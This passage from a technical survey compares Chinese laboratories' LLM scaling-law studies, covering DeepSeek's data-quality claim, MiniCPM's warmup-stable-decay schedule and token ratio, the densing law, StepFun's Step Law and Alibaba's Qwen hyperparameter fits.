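By DeepSeek's own numbers, data quality explains only part of the dispute. OpenWebText2, which closely resembles OpenAI's data, raised the exponent only to 0.578, about a third of the way from DeepMind's 0.50 to OpenAI's 0.73.

Porian's team also used OpenWebText2, and its results further weaken DeepSeek's explanation. Switching between OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb, a broader collection of web pages, changed the exponent by at most 0.03, whereas correcting OpenAI's method changed it by about 0.34. With the method corrected, OpenWebText2 gave a slightly higher exponent than RefinedWeb, 0.518 against 0.497. That difference is in the direction DeepSeek predicted, but the confidence intervals (0.49 to 0.54 and 0.49 to 0.50) overlap.

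Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek got 0.578 on the same text because it ran out of fresh data. OpenWebText2 holds only about 30 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's largest budget, its main fit puts the best run at about 32 billion tokens, and a model a third of the best size would need almost 100 billion. The small models at the largest budgets would have been trained on the collection several times over. If repeated text is worth less than new text, their losses would be too high and the best model size would appear larger than it is, but only at the top of the range. A fitted line would then be too steep. Porian's team presents this as a conjecture and didn't test it. The missing last layer in M cannot account for the gap between DeepSeek's results on its two collections, since DeepSeek presumably counted compute in the same way for both.

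Later experiments are divided on DeepSeek's claim, which implies that the best ratio of tokens to parameters should fall faster with compute when the text is better. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared several methods of selecting text from two large web collections. For all of them, the best ratio stayed at around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, with no significant trend as compute increased. This is good evidence against a strong effect, although text chosen to match a set of tasks isn't necessarily better in DeepSeek's sense.

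*Skaling* (2026) is more favourable to DeepSeek's result. It refits a set of training runs known as Farseer with a formula in which model size and data interact. In this fit, the best ratio falls with compute, with an exponent of −0.11. A separate estimate from numerical gradients of the loss gives −0.14 or −0.15, while DeepSeek's main fit implies −0.05. *Skaling* concludes that the direction of the trend depends on both the data and the architecture. This supports DeepSeek's view that developers should measure their own exponent, but it does not show that data quality is the cause.

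The broadest test of how text quality affects scaling laws is *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Newsha Ardalani co-wrote the 2017 study at the Baidu laboratory and later joined Meta. She and her colleagues trained over 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of a text collection. They removed duplicates, filtered the text by simple rules or had a language model rewrite it. These changes altered the scaling laws, so it is risky to borrow another laboratory's constants. The finding alone does not confirm DeepSeek's more specific claim that better text favours larger models.

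Other developers adopted DeepSeek's claim before anyone had tested it at this scale. The Beijing start-up 01.AI cited it in *Yi* (2024) when explaining how it made a 9-billion-parameter model by adding layers to a smaller one and training it further. 01.AI put the claim more strongly than the evidence allows, writing that the compute given to model size should be "proportional to the quality of the data available". *ScalingFilter* (2024) used the relation in reverse to judge the quality of texts. The method assumes DeepSeek's claim, so its success would be weak support for it. These cases show that by early 2024 Chinese developers were learning about scaling from one another as well as from OpenAI and DeepMind.

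### Objections from Meituan and StepFun

Two other Chinese companies objected to DeepSeek's formulas for training settings. Su and colleagues at Meituan followed OpenAI in holding that the best batch size depends on the loss the model has reached, not on compute alone. Because the loss falls during training, the batch grows over the run under Meituan's rule, while DeepSeek's formula gives one batch size for the whole run.

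The two rules are more similar than they sound. If a developer divides each compute budget well, each budget leads to one final loss, so a rule based on loss can be restated in terms of compute. With Meituan's constants for the C4 dataset, the batch size at the end of such a run grows roughly as C^0.25, compared with DeepSeek's C^0.33. For ten times the compute, Meituan's batch would be 1.8 times as large and DeepSeek's 2.1 times.

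They also have different purposes. Meituan's critical batch size balances time against computation, and in that theory a smaller batch only makes training take longer. DeepSeek looked for the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, and found that smaller batches do worse. Porian and colleagues also found this, contrary to the conventional theory, but they suspect that the optimizer is partly responsible. One of its settings, β₂, controls how long the size of past updates influences new ones. The common value of 0.95 is too low for small batches, which are noisy, and raising it improved their results. With further tuning, small batches might therefore do better than DeepSeek's formula suggests.

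Li and colleagues at StepFun argue that DeepSeek's assumption of a fixed compute budget restricted the combinations of model size and data it sampled, which made the fit less accurate. DeepSeek's formula depends only on total compute, so it gives the same learning rate for any two runs that use the same amount, even if they divide it differently between model size and data. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens uses 6 × 10^20 FLOPs, and so does one with 5 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's formula gives a learning rate of 0.0008 for both. StepFun's formula, which treats model size and data as separate variables, gives 0.0016 for the first and 0.0003 for the second. In StepFun's own test, DeepSeek's settings led to a loss 0.9 per cent above the best.

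Using a formula in C alone makes little difference to a developer who follows the compute-optimal split, because C then determines both N and D. But such a formula may give poor settings for an overtrained model like DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 18 times as many tokens per parameter as the fit recommended for its budget.

StepFun also questioned whether M is a better measure of size than N. It trained models of different shapes on 8 billion tokens, first holding N constant and then M. The best learning rates and batch sizes varied slightly less when N was constant, which suggests that N is the better guide to these settings. But the differences were small, and the trial did not test whether M is better for dividing compute between model and data, which is why DeepSeek had introduced it.

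Two studies from 2026 bear on the argument, though neither is a reply by DeepSeek. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) finds that, at a given learning rate, the best batch size grows with both model size and data. This fits a rule based on compute, like DeepSeek's, better than StepFun's rule, in which batch size depends on data alone. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) fits learning rate and batch size to compute for models that have already had one round of training. Like DeepSeek, it finds that the best learning rate falls and the best batch size rises as compute grows. It tested only two model sizes and three values of each setting, so it supports the direction of DeepSeek's formulas more than their exponents.

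### High-Flyer's chips

High-Flyer had bought most of the chips that DeepSeek's study relied on years before the study, so the study could not have guided their purchase. The fund used machine learning to trade shares and built its own clusters to do so. The first, Fire-Flyer 1, had about 1,100 GPUs. High-Flyer began building the second in 2021, spent about 1 billion yuan on it and equipped it with roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

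In a May 2023 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, Liang described how High-Flyer had built up its stock of GPUs. The firm went from one GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. He said the main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. Researchers who have done a small experiment always want to do a larger one, he said, so High-Flyer had acquired as much computing power as it could.

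This is a belief in scale rather than a calculation from a scaling law. OpenAI's 2020 paper and GPT-3 both came out before High-Flyer built its second cluster, and they may have strengthened Liang's conviction. But none of his stated reasons depends on an exponent, and the growth to 1,000 GPUs came before both. As a trading firm, High-Flyer also had its own uses for the machines, so the purchase was less of a gamble on language models than it looks in hindsight.

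The cluster had ample computing power for the study. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10,000 A100s could do the computation for the 80 trial runs in about an hour and for the 67-billion-parameter model in about a week. The scaling law helped DeepSeek decide how to use machines that its founder already had.

In July 2024 Liang told 36Kr that the best Chinese developers might need twice as much compute as the best foreign ones because of their model designs and training methods, and twice as much again because their models learned less from each token. In total, they might then need four times the compute for the same result. These were rough estimates, but they imply that better methods and better data could substitute for chips, which American export controls had made harder to buy.

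### Later DeepSeek models

DeepSeek soon moved to mixture-of-experts models, which its January 2024 formulas do not cover. Mohanty reports that DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, has about 236 billion parameters, activates 21 billion of them per token and was trained on 8.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, activates 37 billion per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Mohanty's account of the reports on these two models covers attention, experts, number formats and communication between chips, but includes no new fit for dividing compute between model size and training data.

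The January 2024 formulas, which were fitted to dense models, would have been a poor guide for DeepSeek-V3. V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, counting only activated parameters. For that budget the formulas recommend about 200 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens, or 13 tokens per parameter. V3 was trained on 400 tokens per activated parameter, or 22 per parameter if all its parameters are counted. From V2 to V3, compute grew by a factor of 3.2, and activated parameters and tokens each grew by a factor of 1.8. That is close to equal growth in parameters and tokens, but two models are too few to tell whether DeepSeek planned it from a scaling law.

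V3's training settings suggest that DeepSeek no longer applied its 2024 formulas directly. The model's technical report lists a peak learning rate of 0.00022, while the formula gives 0.00027. The batch grew from about 13 million tokens to 63 million over the first 469 billion tokens of training, while the formula gives a constant 31 million. Increasing the batch size during training fits Meituan's rule, but DeepSeek did not give that as its reason for the change.

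In January 2026, DeepSeek published another scaling study, on a question that arises only in sparse models. With researchers at Peking University, it tested Engram, a component that looks up stored information for short runs of tokens. As in an IsoFLOP experiment, the team kept compute constant, but it also fixed the total number of parameters and varied how many of the spare ones went to experts and how many to the lookup memory. The loss followed a U-shaped curve, with the lowest point at a mixture of the two, and the team used this curve to design a model with 27 billion parameters.

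## MiniCPM's case for far more data per parameter

DeepSeek's fit put the best ratio at 14 to 30 tokens per parameter, a range that includes DeepMind's 20. In April 2024, *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, put it at 192. The paper also presented two small models, of 1.2 billion and 2.4 billion parameters, which the team had first described in a blog post that February. It also proposed a way to run scaling experiments with less compute, which has held up better than the ratio.

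### The warmup-stable-decay schedule

Most developers at the time lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again at the end. The developer has to choose the curve's length before training starts. Hu and colleagues tested different lengths on a model of 36 million parameters. Whether they stopped at 20, 40, 60 or 80 tokens per parameter, the loss was lowest when the curve ended at the same point as training. A run planned for 60 tokens per parameter therefore has a higher loss at 20 than a run planned for 20, and a developer who wants a fair measurement at 20 has to train the model again from the start.

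The warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the learning rate to its peak during a short warmup, holds it there for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. The loss declines slowly in the stable stage and drops sharply in the decay, ending at or below that of a cosine run of the same length. In the team's trials, a decay over 10 per cent of the tokens was long enough, but 2.5 per cent was too short.

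The stable stage doesn't depend on when training will end. The developer can save a copy of the model at any point and run the decay from it to see what loss a model finished then would have had. They can then resume training from the saved copy at the high learning rate.

The new schedule reduces the compute a scaling experiment needs. To measure m model sizes at m amounts of data each, a developer using cosine curves needs m × m complete runs, so the compute grows as m². With the new schedule, the developer needs m long runs, each with m short decays branching off. Hu and colleagues count the compute as growing only as m, but that neglects the decays, whose number still grows as m². In their own experiment, each model of N parameters needed one stable run of 60N tokens and six decays totalling 21N, or 81N in all. Six separate runs of the same lengths would have taken 231N, so the schedule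 saved about 65 per cent. The saving would approach 90 per cent with many more data sizes. At 81N tokens per model, the whole experiment took about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, an eighth of the compute for the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

Similar schedules already existed. Hu and colleagues name DeepSeek's as the closest to theirs, and Porian and colleagues list an earlier proposal from research on image models. Porian's team also ran its scaling experiment with a constant learning rate and no decay, which used about half as much compute as the version with cosine curves.

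Later work supports the schedule. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compared a cosine curve with a constant rate that decays over the last 20 per cent of training, tuning the peak rate separately for each, and found almost identical losses. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) offers a partial explanation by showing that a mathematical bound on the error in a much simpler class of problems has the same sudden drop when the rate starts to fall.

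### How the team got 192

The team trained six models of 40 million to 2 billion parameters and ran decays from six points in each, at 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. It measured the losses on five held-out collections of text, counting per byte as DeepSeek had, and fitted DeepMind's third formula to the results. On average, α was 0.29 and β was 0.23. The growth exponents follow from these:

N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) = C^(0.23/0.52) = C^0.44,

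D grows as C^(α/(α+β)) = C^(0.29/0.52) = C^0.56.

In MiniCPM's fit, the best model for ten times the compute is 2.8 times as large and trains on 3.6 times as many tokens. DeepMind's third fit, before Epoch AI corrected it, gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for tokens, so the two teams nearly agreed on how fast each should grow with compute but disagreed on how many tokens to use per parameter. For a budget of 10^23 FLOPs, MiniCPM's ratio of 192 tokens per parameter gives a model of 9.3 billion parameters trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, which is about a third of the size and three times the text that DeepMind's rule gives.

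The MiniCPM exponents also imply that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises by 25 to 30 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. The figure of 192 can therefore be exact at only one compute budget, which the paper does not specify. In the refits of DeepMind's data by Schaeffer and colleagues, the ratio instead falls slightly, by about one token per parameter for each tenfold increase, though with wide uncertainty.

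### An optimum outside the data

The longest runs in the experiment ended at 66 tokens per parameter, counting the decay, far short of 192. At the budget where the loss curves of two models cross, the best size lies between their sizes, so any crossing inside the experiment would put the best ratio below 66. The value of 192 therefore has to come from extending the fitted curves to about three times the longest run. Hu and colleagues also note that the formula fitted poorly at the last checkpoints of two of the models, which is where the extension begins.

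Small errors in such a fit can have large effects. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are really one third, and that the fitted coefficients therefore set the best ratio. If the loss from limited size is c_N/N^(1/3) and the loss from limited data is c_D/D^(1/3), the best split makes the two equal, and

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³.

Moving from 20 to 192 then requires only a 2.1-fold change in c_D/c_N. Better text or a better architecture could conceivably cause that, so the MiniCPM figure is not absurd. But a 25 per cent error in c_D/c_N would nearly double the recommended ratio. *Skaling* also finds that the errors of DeepMind's formula are largest where model size and data are most out of balance. The gap between the ratios recommended by DeepMind's formula and the *Skaling* formula grows with compute, reaching a hundredfold at the compute of the largest current models.

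Another possible cause is that the MiniCPM team left the output layer out of its compute count, as OpenAI had. The MiniCPM paper gives model sizes without embeddings. If the team used the vocabulary of its larger released model, 122,753 tokens, the output layer of the 36-million-parameter model had 63 million parameters, more than the rest of the model. Leaving it out understates the compute used by small models and so favours training them for longer. When Porian's team reproduced OpenAI's count on OpenWebText2, the highest optimal ratio of data to parameters was 2,617, and counting the layer reduced the maximum to 262. The omission cannot be the full explanation, because it should also have raised the exponent for model size, and MiniCPM's is low.

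Hu and colleagues checked their ratio against one outside source, Meta's Llama 2 models. They read the training losses off a published graph and straightened the curves to allow for the cosine schedule. They then estimated that the next size up would overtake the 13-billion-parameter model at 10^23 FLOPs and the 34-billion-parameter model at 5 × 10^23. Dividing these figures by 6N², where N is the number of parameters, gives 99 and 72 tokens per parameter. They call the estimate rough and say it is closer to their ratio than to DeepMind's.

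Even these figures are probably too high, because the calculation used the smaller of the two models at each crossing. Using the geometric mean of the two sizes instead gives about 38 and 35 tokens per parameter, both less than twice DeepMind's figure.

The team attributed the gap to improvements in models since DeepMind's experiments. But Porian and colleagues included most of the improvements in Llama 2 in their set-up, and still found best ratios between 11 and 22 on one collection of text and between 14 and 16 on the other. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports an even lower ratio of 10 to 12. None of these experiments supports an optimum near 192, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a large model to test their law.

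### Small models for phones

One MiniCPM experiment illustrates the case for overtraining, which does not depend on a high compute-optimal ratio of data to parameters. The team estimated that a 36-million-parameter model could match a 170-million-parameter one if it received about four times the training compute. Hu and colleagues present this as consistent with their high ratio, but it is not evidence for that ratio, because the larger model reached the same loss with a quarter of the compute at only about 40 tokens per parameter. The smaller one would have needed more than 3,000. The benefit of the extra training is a model that needs about a fifth of the computation each time someone uses it. On these figures, the computation saved would equal the extra training compute after roughly 80 billion tokens of use.

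The released models follow the same reasoning. The team trained both on 1.1 trillion tokens, which is about 460 per parameter for the larger and 920 for the smaller. The larger one went well beyond the team's own optimum:

| Plan for 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.4B, as trained | 2.4 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 192 tokens per parameter | 3.7 billion | 710 billion |
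| 20 tokens per parameter | 11.5 billion | 230 billion |

Epoch AI's corrected constants imply that the 11.5-billion-parameter model would have had a loss about 2 per cent lower than MiniCPM-2.4B's, but it would have been of little use on a phone. At four bits per parameter, MiniCPM-2.4B takes up 2 gigabytes, and the larger model would take up nearly 6. The team ran MiniCPM-2.4B at 5.8 tokens a second on an iPhone 12, which has 4 gigabytes of memory, and at 18 on an iPhone 15 Pro. It ran at fewer than two tokens a second on some older Android phones.

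MiniCPM-2.4B scored higher than Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter version on most of the team's tests, partly because of its high token count and partly because the team mixed curated questions and answers into the decay stage, when the loss falls fastest. The team compared this mix with ordinary text in two decay runs that started from the same checkpoint and were followed by the same fine-tuning. The mix raised the score on MMLU from 44.6 to 50.9 and on C-Eval, a Chinese exam test, from 40.0 to 52.6.

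### What later developers took up

MiniCPM's warmup-stable-decay schedule spread further than its ratio of data to parameters. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses the schedule for all its pretraining runs, which range from 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, but still gives 20 tokens per parameter as compute-optimal.

Token counts per parameter began rising before MiniCPM. The figures below come from an Epoch AI table, except for MiniCPM's. The last column counts only activated parameters.

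| Model | Date | Tokens per parameter | Per activated parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-13B | October 2023 | 245 | 245 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 91 | 91 |
| Qwen-72B | November 2023 | 42 | 42 |
| MiniCPM-2.4B | February 2024 | 458 | 458 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 96 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 248 | 248 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
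| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 484 |

Alibaba's two Qwen2.5 models suggest that such ratios can come from training each model on all the text available. Both trained on about 18 trillion tokens, which seems to have been all the text Alibaba had prepared, so the smaller model has more tokens per parameter. A developer aiming for one compute-optimal ratio would have given the larger model more text.

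The trend extends beyond China. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Meta's smallest Llama 3 model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and describes this as deliberate overtraining. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of data to activated parameters grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times DeepMind's ratio. These figures are not evidence that the optimal ratio changed, because developers who overtrain on purpose would produce the same figures.

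### The densing law

In December 2024 the same group proposed "capability density" as a measure of a model's ability per parameter (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, *Densing Law of LLMs*, 2024). A model's density is its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test scores. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 4-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

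To find effective sizes, the team trained six reference models of 5 million to 800 million parameters, again with warmup-stable-decay and 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. It used DeepMind's type of formula to predict the loss on test answers from size and data, then an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into a score. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives that version's doubling time as 3.5 months. At that rate, a model could match the best of a year earlier with about an eleventh of the parameters.

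Xiao and colleagues calculate effective size by assuming a reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density simply by overtraining it, for example on 18 trillion tokens. Part of the trend may therefore reflect longer, more expensive training rather than better methods. The reference curve is also a long extrapolation, since the largest reference model was trained on only about 50 billion tokens. The team warns that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

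*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) challenges the densing law with 1,400 factual questions, ranging from easy to very obscure. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper calls this a falsification. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, also finds the law suspect but disputes the word "falsification", because the result concerns only this set of questions. Xiao's team had tested mainly reasoning, mathematics and programming, where a small model can improve without storing more facts. For a company that puts models on phones, this means that longer training and better text may let a small model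 match a larger one at reasoning, but the small model will probably still store fewer facts.

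## StepFun and Alibaba on learning rate and batch size

After choosing a model's size and number of training tokens, a developer must still set the learning rate and batch size. Poor choices waste compute. With too low a learning rate, the model learns less from each update than it could, and too high a rate can make the loss jump or diverge. Poor settings can also distort a scaling fit, as they did in OpenAI's 2020 study.

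StepFun, the Shanghai company that criticized DeepSeek's formulas, published a very large study of learning rate and batch size in March 2025. Alibaba had begun fitting its own formulas for its Qwen models by 2024, but it has never published them.

### Step Law

Li and colleagues at StepFun trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total. This took nearly a million hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and by their estimate more than a million dollars. They call the result Step Law:

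learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307,

batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens.

Doubling the data raises the best learning rate by 24 per cent and the best batch size by 49 per cent. Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by 39 per cent and leaves the best batch size unchanged.

To fit the formulas, the team used seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters and five amounts of data from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. For each combination it tested, it tried learning rates from about 0.0007 to 0.008 and batches from 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens to find the pair with the lowest loss. The loss had a single minimum with a nearly flat region around it, so a search could not get stuck at a worse minimum, and small errors in the settings raised the loss only slightly. The team then took logarithms and fitted straight lines to the best settings. It cited DeepMind's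 paper for parts of this method, including using a smoothed training loss instead of a validation loss.

StepFun reserved a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens as a test case. Here N^(−0.713) is about 3.8 × 10^−7 and D^0.307 is about 2,400, so Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.0016. Its batch formula gives a batch of 1.1 million tokens, or about 90,000 updates. DeepSeek's formulas, which depend only on total compute, give a learning rate of 0.0008 and a batch of 1.8 million tokens, or about 55,000 updates.

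### The comparison with earlier formulas

For the test case, StepFun trained 120 models with different settings and measured how far the settings given by each formula fell short of the best loss. The last column of the table shows the estimated extra text a developer would need to make up the difference, if Epoch AI's corrected version of DeepMind's third formula applies to StepFun's data.

| Formula | Learning rate | Batch size, tokens | Loss above the best | Extra text needed |
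|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.0003 | Depends on the loss | 0.951% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 0.0008 | 1.8 million | 0.926% | 38% |
| Porian and colleagues, 2024 | 0.0021 | 1.6 million | 0.371% | 13% |
| Step Law, 2025 | 0.0016 | 1.1 million | 0.094% | 3% |

Closing the 0.9 per cent gap would take over a third more training. OpenAI's rule also cannot set the learning rate for models of about 12 billion parameters or more, because it subtracts a multiple of the logarithm of model size from a constant, and the result reaches zero at about that size.

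The comparison is less fair to DeepSeek than it appears, because DeepSeek's formulas suit compute-optimal runs and StepFun's test model had 100 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, DeepSeek's fit gives an optimum of about 2.2 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. For that run, Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.0007, almost the same as DeepSeek's 0.0008, so the learning rates in StepFun's test differ mainly because the model was overtrained. The batch sizes still differ for the compute-optimal run, with 0.7 million tokens from Step Law and 1.8 million from DeepSeek. In StepFun's defence, most developers now overtrain their models and need a formula suited to that.

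The learning-rate schedules also differ. StepFun lowered the rate to 0.00001 by the end of every run, whatever its peak. Li and colleagues note that most earlier studies ended at a fixed fraction of the peak, commonly a tenth. With a peak of 0.0016, a final rate of a tenth would be 16 times StepFun's. The team compared the two schedules on a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens, and found that the best peak was lower when the rate ended at a tenth of it. A formula fitted under the older schedule will therefore give too low a peak for StepFun's. StepFun attributes the good result of the formula by Porian and colleagues partly to their very low final rate.

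Step Law also had an advantage because the test used the same architecture and text mixture StepFun had used to fit it. The next-largest dense run in StepFun's list used the same model size as the test and 57 billion tokens. If the team included that run in the fit, the test required little extrapolation.

Li and colleagues tested Step Law by training models on three other mixtures of text, one about a third Chinese and two with 32 and 57 per cent computer code. The formula's settings came within 0.25 per cent of the lowest loss on all three. This is good evidence that the best settings do not depend much on the text, at least for StepFun's models.

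### Results from other laboratories

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, from a European project, provides an independent check on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. It also found power laws, but with smaller exponents than StepFun's. The learning rate varies as N^(−0.417) × D^0.086, and the batch size grows as D^0.460, with a weak dependence on model size. For StepFun's test case, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0006, roughly a third of Step Law's. The schedule may explain part of this difference, since the European project held the rate at its peak for 80 per cent of each run, while StepFun lowered it steadily after the warmup. Even for the project's own largest model, which was kept out of the fit, the predicted learning rates differed from the best ones tested by 37 per cent on average.

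Some teams have found that the best learning rate falls as the amount of data grows, the opposite of Step Law. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that it varies as D^(−0.351). The team kept the batch at 4 million tokens and held the learning rate constant after the warmup. The OpenEuroLLM experiments show how both results can be right. When the researchers tuned the two settings together, the best batch size grew with the amount of data, and the larger batch needed a higher learning rate. With the batch size fixed, the best learning rate fell as the data grew. A developer whose cluster determines the batch size should therefore not take the learning rate from Step Law.

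Zhou and colleagues also compared fitted formulas with the main alternative, which uses theoretical rules to transfer settings from a small model. Meituan had used this method for LongCat-Flash. On sparse models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens, the fitted learning rate gave better scores on English and Chinese exams than the transferred settings. This supports StepFun's general approach of fitting formulas, even though the two teams' formulas have opposite signs for data.

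Step Law works poorly for very small models. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested it in September 2026 on models of 0.25 million to 2 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Across 25 combinations of size and data, Step Law's learning rate was too high by a median factor of 4.0, and by 2.4 to 6.6 times in individual cases. A power law still described the best settings, but with different constants:

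learning rate = 0.0985 × N^(−0.508) × D^0.238,

batch size = 0.00036 × D^0.931 tokens.

The best batch size again did not depend on model size, so this part of Step Law held far outside its original range. The team used only one random starting point for each run, a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and a different warmup from StepFun's, so some of the discrepancy may come from the set-up. Planners use models with about 2 million parameters in trials, and Meituan's trials started at 1 million. In the first part of the Romanyukov experiment, Step Law's settings raised the loss by a median of 3.6 per cent, enough to distort a scaling fit that includes models this small.

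Li and colleagues also claimed that Step Law holds for mixture-of-experts models regardless of their sparsity, the share of parameters that stay idle for each token. They tested 16 combinations of design and data, and the law's settings gave a loss within 0.5 per cent of the best in all of them. But the sparsest model still activated about 9 per cent of its parameters, compared with 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) compares a dense model with one that activates only a sixty-fourth of its experts, keeping activated parameters and data the same, and finds that the best settings shift.

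The payments company Ant Group had reported such a difference the year before in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), its paper on the Ling 2.0 models. Ant followed DeepSeek in fitting batch size and learning rate to compute, and found that large sparse models need bigger batches and lower learning rates than dense ones. In the 2026 study, at a fixed sparsity, batch size depends on data, as in StepFun's formula, and learning rate depends on compute, as in DeepSeek's.

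### Alibaba's Qwen models

Alibaba described its own search three months before StepFun published Step Law. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) cites both the OpenAI and DeepMind papers and explains that earlier teams had mostly used scaling laws to choose a model's size for a given compute budget. Alibaba used them to choose the learning rate and batch size for models whose sizes it had already chosen.

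The team measured how the best settings vary with model size and data, the same two quantities StepFun used. It trained dense models of 44 million to 14 billion parameters and sparse models with 44 million to 1 billion activated parameters, on 0.8 billion to 600 billion tokens. Its largest trial model was 14 times the size of StepFun's. The team then used the settings to model the final loss, and used the result to design sparse models to match its dense models of 14 billion and 72 billion parameters.

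Alibaba then trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as in its longest trial and up from 7 trillion for Qwen2. It did not publish the constants or the size of the errors, so outsiders cannot tell how well the formulas extrapolated.

For the next generation, Qwen3, Alibaba doubled the training data to 36 trillion tokens. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it fitted the learning rate and batch size again, based on the stage of training as well as the model and data. It divided training into a general stage of about 30 trillion tokens, a stage of about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and a shorter stage on long documents. It then used the predicted values for each dense or sparse model.

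Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the full 36 trillion tokens, which is about 1,100 tokens per parameter for the largest dense model and 60,000 for the smallest. Under DeepMind's rule, the compute for the 32-billion-parameter model would have trained a 240-billion-parameter model on 4.8 trillion tokens. Alibaba credited the two papers for the technique of fitting power laws to small runs, but did not follow either paper's advice on dividing compute between model size and data.

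In August 2026, Alibaba published much more about how well its formulas performed. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a sparse model that activates 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token. The team had changed the architecture and switched to Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole. It suspected the settings used for Qwen3.5 no longer suited the model, so it fitted new formulas, again citing OpenAI's 2020 paper. The new formulas gave much larger batches and higher learning rates.

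The team tested the recommendations on a sparse model with 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them activated, trained on 419 billion tokens. The last column shows the average score on seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and languages.

| Settings | Batch size, tokens | Learning rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New formulas | 8.4 million | 0.0018 | 60.6 |
| Learning rate divided by 1.4 | 8.4 million | 0.0012 | 59.1 |
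| Learning rate multiplied by 1.4 | 8.4 million | 0.0025 | 60.1 |
| Batch 25 per cent larger | 10.5 million | 0.0020 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.5 settings | 4.2 million | 0.0007 | 56.4 |

The first four runs ended with nearly the same loss, which confirms StepFun's observation that loss changes little near the best settings. The old settings gave a loss 0.0078 higher and a score four points lower. Small differences in loss can therefore matter to users, although Alibaba scored each run only once. DeepSeek's gap from the best loss in the StepFun test was larger, at about 0.02, if that best loss was near the 2.4 that Epoch AI's constants predict.

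For this model, Step Law gives a batch of 2.5 million tokens and, counting only activated parameters, a learning rate of 0.0006. Both are closer to the old Qwen settings than to the new ones, so they would probably have performed about as poorly as the old ones. StepFun had fitted Step Law with an older optimizer, AdamW. Alibaba changed the optimizer and the architecture together, so it is unclear which change moved the best settings. Either way, the constants were out of date within a year and a half.

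In a second test, the team trained a smaller model on 4 trillion tokens. The new formulas gave a batch size of 25.2 million tokens, which produced a loss about 0.5 per cent lower than the old setting of 12.6 million. A batch of 37.7 million did almost as well. In both tests the calculated batch was twice the old one, and between the two tests it tripled as the data grew 9.5-fold. If batch size depends on data alone, as StepFun holds, this implies an exponent of about 0.49, somewhat below Step Law's 0.571.

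Alibaba also tried starting with a small batch and increasing it during training, as DeepSeek had done for V3 and as Meituan recommends on theoretical grounds. The final loss was no better, and the run needed 18.8 per cent more updates. Alibaba now uses one batch size throughout.

### Farseer

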